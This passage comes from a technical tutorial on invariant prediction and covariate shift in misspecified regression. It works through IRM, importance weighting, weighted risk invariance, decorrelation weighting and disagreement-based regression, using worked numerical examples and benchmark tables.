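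### When a restricted predictor helps

If the true mechanism is linear, it can help to keep $\mathcal G$ linear and make only $\mathcal F$ flexible. A set then passes only if the mean of $Y$ given its inputs is linear and the same in every environment. Suppose $Y=X_1+N$ and its effect is $X_2=Y^3+N_2$. The mean of $Y$ is linear given $X_1$ but nonlinear given both inputs, so the tester can detect a pattern in the errors of any linear predictor that relies on $X_2$. This can exclude $X_2$ with data from a single environment. Gu and colleagues show that identification from one environment is sometimes possible with this combination but impossible when both classes are linear or both are unrestricted.

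The restriction is only as reliable as the knowledge used to choose it. In the quadratic example, it would lead to the wrong answer, because the mean of $Y$ is a curved function of the cause but an exactly linear function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. A linear predictor would choose the pair without any penalty, even with the most flexible tester available.

### Flexible representations can hide the spurious feature

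If a method that chooses among inputs excludes $X_2$, the predictor can't use it anywhere. IRM lacks this safeguard because it learns a representation, and a flexible representation can ignore a spurious feature in one region and use it in another. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

In their setup, a label generates two groups of hidden features. The first group relates to the label in the same way everywhere, while the second has a different average in each environment. The inputs are some function of both groups. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when the unstable ones are close to values typical of a training environment, and all the features otherwise. On the training data, it agrees with the ideal invariant predictor except on a fraction of inputs that shrinks exponentially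 with the number of unstable features, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a new environment whose unstable features are far enough from those in every training environment, it makes the same predictions as a model trained the ordinary way on almost every input.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, though training may not find it. The training loss and the penalty barely distinguish it from the ideal predictor, so which of the two training finds depends on the network's design and the optimiser. A straight line can't behave one way near the training data and another way elsewhere, but the same rigidity made it miss the curve.

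More environments close some of these gaps, since each one adds a region where the predictor is constrained. Gu and colleagues note that the required number of environments grows with the dimension of the representation, even when the representation is linear. They conjecture that no finite number may be enough for sufficiently flexible representations.

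## Can reweighting the data remove the effect?

An analyst can keep the straight line and reweight the data instead of making the model flexible enough to fit the curve. The best lines in A and B differ only because they are fitted to the same curve over different distributions of $X_1$. Reweighting the data so that $X_1$ has the same distribution in both environments therefore makes the best lines the same.

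This technique is called *importance weighting*. Shimodaira proposed it in 2000 for predicting outcomes in a test population whose inputs differ from those in the training data. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* gives the identity behind it:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]=\mathbb E_p\big[(Y-g(X))^2\,r(X)\big],\qquad r(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Here $p$ is the density of the inputs in the available data, $q$ is the density the analyst wants, and $g$ is any predictor. An observation counts double if its inputs are twice as common under $q$ as under $p$. The identity requires $Y$ given $X$ to have the same distribution under both densities. To compare environments, the analyst reweights the data from each one to the same $q$.

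### What the weights cost

Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, $n$ observations with weights $w$ are as informative as $n(\mathbb E[w])^2/\mathbb E[w^2]$ equally weighted ones. If two normal distributions have the same variance $v$ and means $d$ apart, weighting one to match the other reduces the effective sample size from $n$ to $ne^{-d^2/v}$.

Reweighting A to match B therefore divides the effective sample size by $e^8$, or about 2,981. The weight of an observation at $x$ is $e^{4x-4}$, which is about 0.02 at $x=0$ and 55 at $x=2$. Only about two in a thousand of A's observations lie above 2, so a few observations determine the whole fit.

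Reweighting both environments to mean 1 and the original variance, as in the earlier check for a changed mechanism, loses much less data. It divides each environment's effective sample size by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A third option is to weight each observation in A by B's density at that point, and each observation in B by A's density. Both environments then have a distribution proportional to the product of the two densities, which is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.25. This divides each effective sample size by about 4.4.

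| Common distribution of $X_1$ | Divisor for A | Divisor for B | Best line in both | Unweighted risk in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own | 2,981 | 1 | $-1.75+3x$ | 6.625 and 0.625 |
| Mean 1, variance 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | $-0.25+2x$ | 1.375 and 1.375 |
| Mean 1, variance 0.25 | 4.4 | 4.4 | $-0.375+2x$ | 1.52 and 1.52 |

The divisors multiply when several independent causes shift. With three causes that each shift as $X_1$ does, the last two options divide the samples by about 400 and 84. Weighting also can't make up for a lack of overlap, because the divisors grow quickly as the environments separate. If the variance of $X_1$ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the divisors for a single cause are about 485 million and 710,000.

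Reweighting makes the two fits equal but not correct. Both lines with slope 2 have a higher risk in A and in B than the ordinary pooled line, whose risk is 1.125 in each. The slope also depends on the chosen distribution (centring both environments on 0.5 would give 1.5), so it is not a unique effect of $X_1$.

### When the weights have to be estimated

The analyst rarely knows the densities. Estimating each one separately and dividing magnifies the errors, so many methods estimate the ratio directly. Even then, flexible estimates of the ratio converge more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, and the error carries over to the fitted line. Errors in the weights can then make the two weighted lines differ, so the relation looks unstable again.

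*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation* reduces this error by also estimating the conditional mean. With $\hat r$ for the estimated ratio, $\hat f$ for a flexible estimate of the mean of $Y$ and $g$ for a candidate line, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\{(Y_i-g(X_i))^2-(\hat f(X_i)-g(X_i))^2\big\}\,\hat r(X_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\hat f(\tilde X_j)-g(\tilde X_j)\big)^2.$$

The first sum runs over $n$ labelled observations from the source, and the second over $m$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde X_j$ from the target. If $\hat r$ is correct, the two terms with $\hat f$ cancel on average. If $\hat f$ is correct, the average of the first sum doesn't depend on $g$, and minimizing the second gives the line closest to the true curve over the target's inputs. The method therefore needs only one of the two estimates to be consistent. It computes both estimates on one half of the data, evaluates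 the formula on the other half, then swaps the halves.

This is useful for someone who needs a simple predictor for a new population. It is less useful for testing invariance, because an analyst with a reliable $\hat f$ can compare the estimated curves between environments directly. The theory also requires a bounded density ratio, which A and B don't have.

### Which inputs should match?

The weights in the quadratic example depend on $X_1$ because $X_1$ is known to be the cause. An analyst looking for the causes doesn't know which inputs to match, and Wong and colleagues warn that matching all of them can destroy a true invariance.

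The invented hospitals show how. Cancer affects 10% of smokers at both, but hospital A refers 5% of patients without cancer to a specialist and B refers 20%. Suppose the analyst weights B's records so that smoking and referral have the same joint distribution as at A. Among smokers, 13.5% have a referral at A and 27% at B, so the weights make referred smokers rarer in B's data. One third of B's referred smokers have cancer, compared with 1.4% of its other smokers. After weighting, the cancer rate among B's smokers is

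$$0.135\times 0.333+0.865\times 0.014\approx 5.7\%.$$

The rate at A is still 10%, so smoking's relation to $Y$ now looks unstable. If both hospitals had the same referral rule, matching both inputs would have left the rate at 10%. Matching all inputs is therefore safe under ordinary covariate shift, but not when a spurious feature's relation to $Y$ changes, which is the case invariance methods are meant to handle.

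A method that tests sets of inputs one at a time can avoid the circularity by using different weights for each set. To test $S$, it would match only the distribution of $X_S$ across environments. If $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every environment, then the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ is also the same after weighting, so even misspecified linear fits will not differ between environments.

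In the original example, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and only $X_1$ shifts. After matching on $X_1$, the set $\{X_1\}$ passes a linear test, and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ passes as before. The empty set fails because it involves no matching and $Y$ has a higher mean in B. The set $\{X_2\}$ fails because, at any value of $X_2$, $Y$ averages $0.5X_2$ in A and more than that in B. Invariant causal prediction would then correctly return $X_1$, whereas the unweighted linear version returned both inputs.

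The weights have to change with each candidate set being tested. If the analyst matched the distribution of $X_1$ across environments for every set, $Y$ would have the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set would pass the invariance test and the method would report no causes.

### Weighted risk invariance

Separate weights for every subset are impractical when the inputs are pixels. Wong and colleagues instead learn the features and the weights together. Their method, *weighted risk invariance* (WRI), modifies V-REx by comparing weighted losses. For environments $i$ and $j$, let

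$$R^{i,j}(f)=\mathbb E_i\big[p_j(X_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the density of the causal features in environment $j$. The training objective is

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}\big(R^{i,j}(f)-R^{j,i}(f)\big)^2.$$

With equal weights for all observations, WRI's penalty reduces to that of V-REx. With the density weights, it is zero for every predictor that uses only the causal features, correct or not, because both weighted losses average the same expected loss over the product $p_i p_j$. In the quadratic example, every line in $X_1$ therefore has zero penalty, including the pooled line, which had an IRMv1 penalty of 8. If $X_1$ is the only input, WRI returns the pooled line, so it avoids the collapse that a hard IRMv1 constraint causes.

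The converse, that a predictor with zero penalty uses only causal features, needs stronger assumptions. Wong and colleagues prove it for linear regression when $Y$ is a linear function of its causes plus normal noise, and each spurious feature is a multiple of $Y$ plus normal noise. The theorem requires more environments than spurious features, and the environments must differ enough from one another. Formally, the number of pairs of environments must exceed twice the number of spurious features, so one spurious feature requires at least three environments.

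The quadratic example shows why both requirements matter. Suppose again that B adds 1 to $X_2$. When A and B are the only environments, the predictor $X_1+0.5X_2-0.25$ has the same weighted loss in both, so WRI accepts it even though the relation between $Y$ and $(X_1, X_2)$ has changed.

Now add environment C, in which $X_1$ has mean 1, and let it add 2 to $X_2$. If the system were linear, with $Y=X_1+N$ and $X_2=Y+N_2$ before the added constants, no linear predictor that uses $X_2$ could pass all three comparisons. With the quadratic mechanism,

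$$-0.28+1.69X_1+0.125X_2$$

passes all three. Its average risk is 0.80, against 1.01 for the best line in $X_1$ alone, so WRI would still give the effect some weight. Misspecification therefore never makes WRI penalise a predictor based on the cause, but it can let one based on an effect through.

### How the algorithm learns the weights

The density $p_j(X_{\text{inv}})$ is unknown, as are the causal features, so Wong and colleagues alternate between two steps to estimate it. They hold the densities fixed and train the predictor with the WRI penalty, then hold the predictor fixed and update a density model for each environment, using the features that the predictor has learned. Setting all the weights to zero would make the penalty vanish, so they add a term that rewards high estimated densities.

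Wong and colleagues choose density weights over density ratios because ratios can be extremely large. In the quadratic example, the ratio of B's density to A's has no upper limit, while B's density is never more than about 10.4 times its average over A's observations. But density weights are small when environments overlap little, which makes the penalty small too. In the example, the weighting multiplies both losses by about 0.054 and their squared difference by about 0.003. They report that the size of the penalty varies so much in practice that $\lambda$ is hard to choose, and they rescale the penalty during training.

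The alternating procedure is not guaranteed to converge to the causal features. In a two-input linear simulation, where the features are easy to separate and the exact normal densities are known, it reduced the weight on the spurious feature to zero, even when training started with all the weight on that feature.

### Coloured digits with uneven noise

The main experiment uses a version of Colored MNIST in which label noise depends on the digit. Wong and colleagues flipped the labels of digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 with probability 5%, and the labels of other digits with probability 25%. In a second version, they also varied the mix of digits between environments. They placed 65% of the images of low-noise digits in the first training environment and 5% in the second, so these images make up about 78% of the first environment and 6% of the second. The table gives mean test accuracy (%) over five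 runs, with standard errors.

| Method | Same mix of digits | Shifted mix of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |
| WRI | 75.1 ± 2.9 | 74.7 ± 3.8 |

WRI does best in both versions and loses almost nothing when the digits shift. V-REx drops by 9.2 points, nearly three standard errors of the difference. IRM's drop is only about one standard error, so it could be chance. A predictor that read every digit correctly would score about 83%, so even WRI has room to improve.

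These losses can't be attributed to misspecification alone, because the uneven label noise makes V-REx penalise even a predictor that reads the digit perfectly, as it did the correct predictor in the hospital example. A simplified version of the data, with the digit and the colour as the only inputs, confirms this. Under the shift, the V-REx penalty was higher for the best predictor based on the digit (0.0011) than for the best one based on colour (0.0004), while the WRI penalty was lower for the digit (0) than for colour (0.0008). The predictor based on the digit was correct in this test, so the class of functions didn't cause the V-REx result.

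WRI also led by almost eight points when the mix of digits was the same in all environments, so the weights had no shift to correct. Part of its advantage must therefore come from something other than correcting a shift, possibly how the penalties behave in training. The settings for all methods were chosen using validation data from the test environment, which an analyst usually lacks.

A simulation with 20 inputs varied the shift more gradually. When the causal features had the same mean in every environment, WRI was 55.9% accurate and V-REx 52.5%. At the largest difference in means, WRI was 56.1% accurate and V-REx 56.8%. The standard errors are one to three points, but there is no sign that WRI's lead grows with the shift it is meant to correct. This may be because weights are less useful when environments overlap less.

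On five standard image benchmarks, average accuracy was 62.5% for WRI, 62.0% for ordinary training, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM. Most of the spread comes from DomainNet, where IRM and V-REx did badly. On the other four benchmarks, the averages all lie between 69.2% and 69.9%. Mixup and CORAL, which have no causal motivation, matched WRI across the five benchmarks.

### Weights that decorrelate the inputs

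Another group of methods needs neither several environments nor any knowledge of the causes. It weights a single dataset so that its inputs become uncorrelated, because correlation is what lets a small misspecification move the coefficients a long way. Shen and colleagues show that, after weighting, the error in the coefficients is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[w^2]}{n}},$$

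where $\delta$ bounds the departure from a line, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\tilde\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. Weighting increases $\tilde\gamma$, which reduces the first term, but it also increases $\mathbb E[w^2]$ in the second.

To find the weights, they shuffle each column of the data separately, which gives a copy in which each input keeps its distribution but is independent of the others. They then train a classifier to tell the copy from the original and weight each original observation by the classifier's estimated odds that it belongs to the copy.

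In the earlier example of a small step at $X_1=X_2$, decorrelating the highly correlated dataset would make its slopes match those of the uncorrelated one. But reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For two normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, exact weights divide it by $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}$, which is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.4 and infinite from 0.5 upwards. A classifier fitted to a finite sample gives finite weights, but these can remove only part of a strong correlation.

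Kuang and colleagues instead choose the weights and the regression coefficients together. They minimise the weighted squared error while limiting the weighted covariance of every pair of inputs and the variance of the weights. The table compares their method and that of Shen and colleagues with ordinary least squares. The coefficient error is the sum of absolute errors. In the last two rows, this sum covers only the unstable features. Test error is averaged over several test environments.

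| Simulation | Coefficient error, unweighted → weighted | Test error, unweighted → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Shen, correlation 0.9, $n=500$ | 3.24 → 3.42 | 1.382 → 1.385 |
| Shen, correlation 0.9, $n=2{,}000$ | 3.18 → 2.81 | 1.61 → 1.38 |
| Shen, correlation 0.9, $n=10{,}000$ | 3.17 → 2.76 | 1.57 → 1.27 |
| Kuang, 10 inputs, $n=2{,}000$ | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0.486 → 0.476 |
| Kuang, 40 inputs, $n=2{,}000$ | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.532 → 0.490 |

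As the formula suggests, the weights didn't help in the smallest sample. They also improved the coefficients much less with 40 inputs, which have 780 pairs to decorrelate, than with 10, which have 45.

The simulation by Kuang and colleagues is better evidence about misspecification than the one by Shen and colleagues. Its omitted term is a product of three inputs, which a linear model can't represent. Shen and colleagues added a departure from linearity that is itself a linear function of the inputs, so a linear model is correct within each dataset. They measure coefficient error against the coefficients from before that function was added.

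They trained models on weather and air-pollution records from one US state and tested them on ten. The weighted regression did worse than the alternatives in states with weather similar to the training state's and better in states where the weather differed most.

Decorrelation doesn't remove the drift in the quadratic example. With $X_1$ as the only input, there is nothing to decorrelate, so the slopes remain 1 and 3. Adding the unstable feature $V=X_1^2+M$ doesn't help either. In A, $V$ and $X_1$ are already uncorrelated because $X_1$ is symmetric around zero, yet $V$ still gets a weight of $1/6$ because it substitutes for the missing $X_1^2$ term. Kuang and colleagues note that one can also decorrelate powers of the inputs, but an analyst who thinks of decorrelating $V$ from $X_1^2$ could add $X_1^2$ to the model instead.

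Reweighting is harder to use when an input is an effect of $Y$. Kuang and colleagues use a definition of unstable features that excludes such inputs. In the example with $X_2$, the mean of $Y$ given both inputs is exactly $X_1+0.5X_2$. Because this linear model is correct, it stays the best one under any weights that depend only on the inputs, so no such weighting can remove $X_2$.

### Limiting the damage without knowing the shift

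These methods all reweight the observations before fitting. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that instead changes which predictions the fit compares, and it needs no information about the test inputs. The paper starts from misspecification amplification, in which a shift in the inputs multiplies a small modelling error.

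The problem can arise with only two candidate functions. Suppose the first is wrong by 0.1 at every input, while the second is right on 96% of the training inputs and wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4%. Excluding noise, both have a mean squared error of about 0.01 in training, but the second function's error is slightly lower, so least squares selects it however large the sample is. If the test inputs all come from the 4%, the second function's mean squared error rises to almost 0.25, while the first function's stays at 0.01. No input is more than 25 times as likely in the test data as in training, and the second function's error grows by about the same factor.

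The proposed estimator, *disagreement-based regression*, compares functions only where their predictions differ substantially:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\max_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\,\big\{(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two functions in the example differ by only 0.1 on the 96% of inputs, so setting $\tau=0.3$ drops those inputs. On the rest, they differ by about 0.4 or more, and the first function is clearly better. The second function's many small gains elsewhere can no longer offset its large error in a rare region.

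Suppose that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean at every input and that no input is more than $C$ times as likely in the test as in training. With $\tau=3\varepsilon$, the squared error on the test data, apart from noise, is then at most

$$17\,\varepsilon^2+O\!\left(C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions. The second term vanishes as the sample grows, while the error of least squares can remain as high as $C\varepsilon^2$. In large samples, the new guarantee is therefore stronger only if $C$ exceeds 17. A variant lowers the 17 to 10 but converges more slowly. The estimator also seems too hard to compute in practice, because the indicator makes the objective neither smooth nor convex.

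The guarantee is weak for a straight line fitted to the quadratic curve. Between $-2$ and 4, which covers almost all the data from A and B, every line is wrong by at least 2.25 somewhere, so $17\varepsilon^2$ is about 86, and $C$ is infinite. The method is designed for a model class whose best member has a small error at every input, and it limits prediction error. It doesn't make the best lines in two environments agree or show which inputs are causes.
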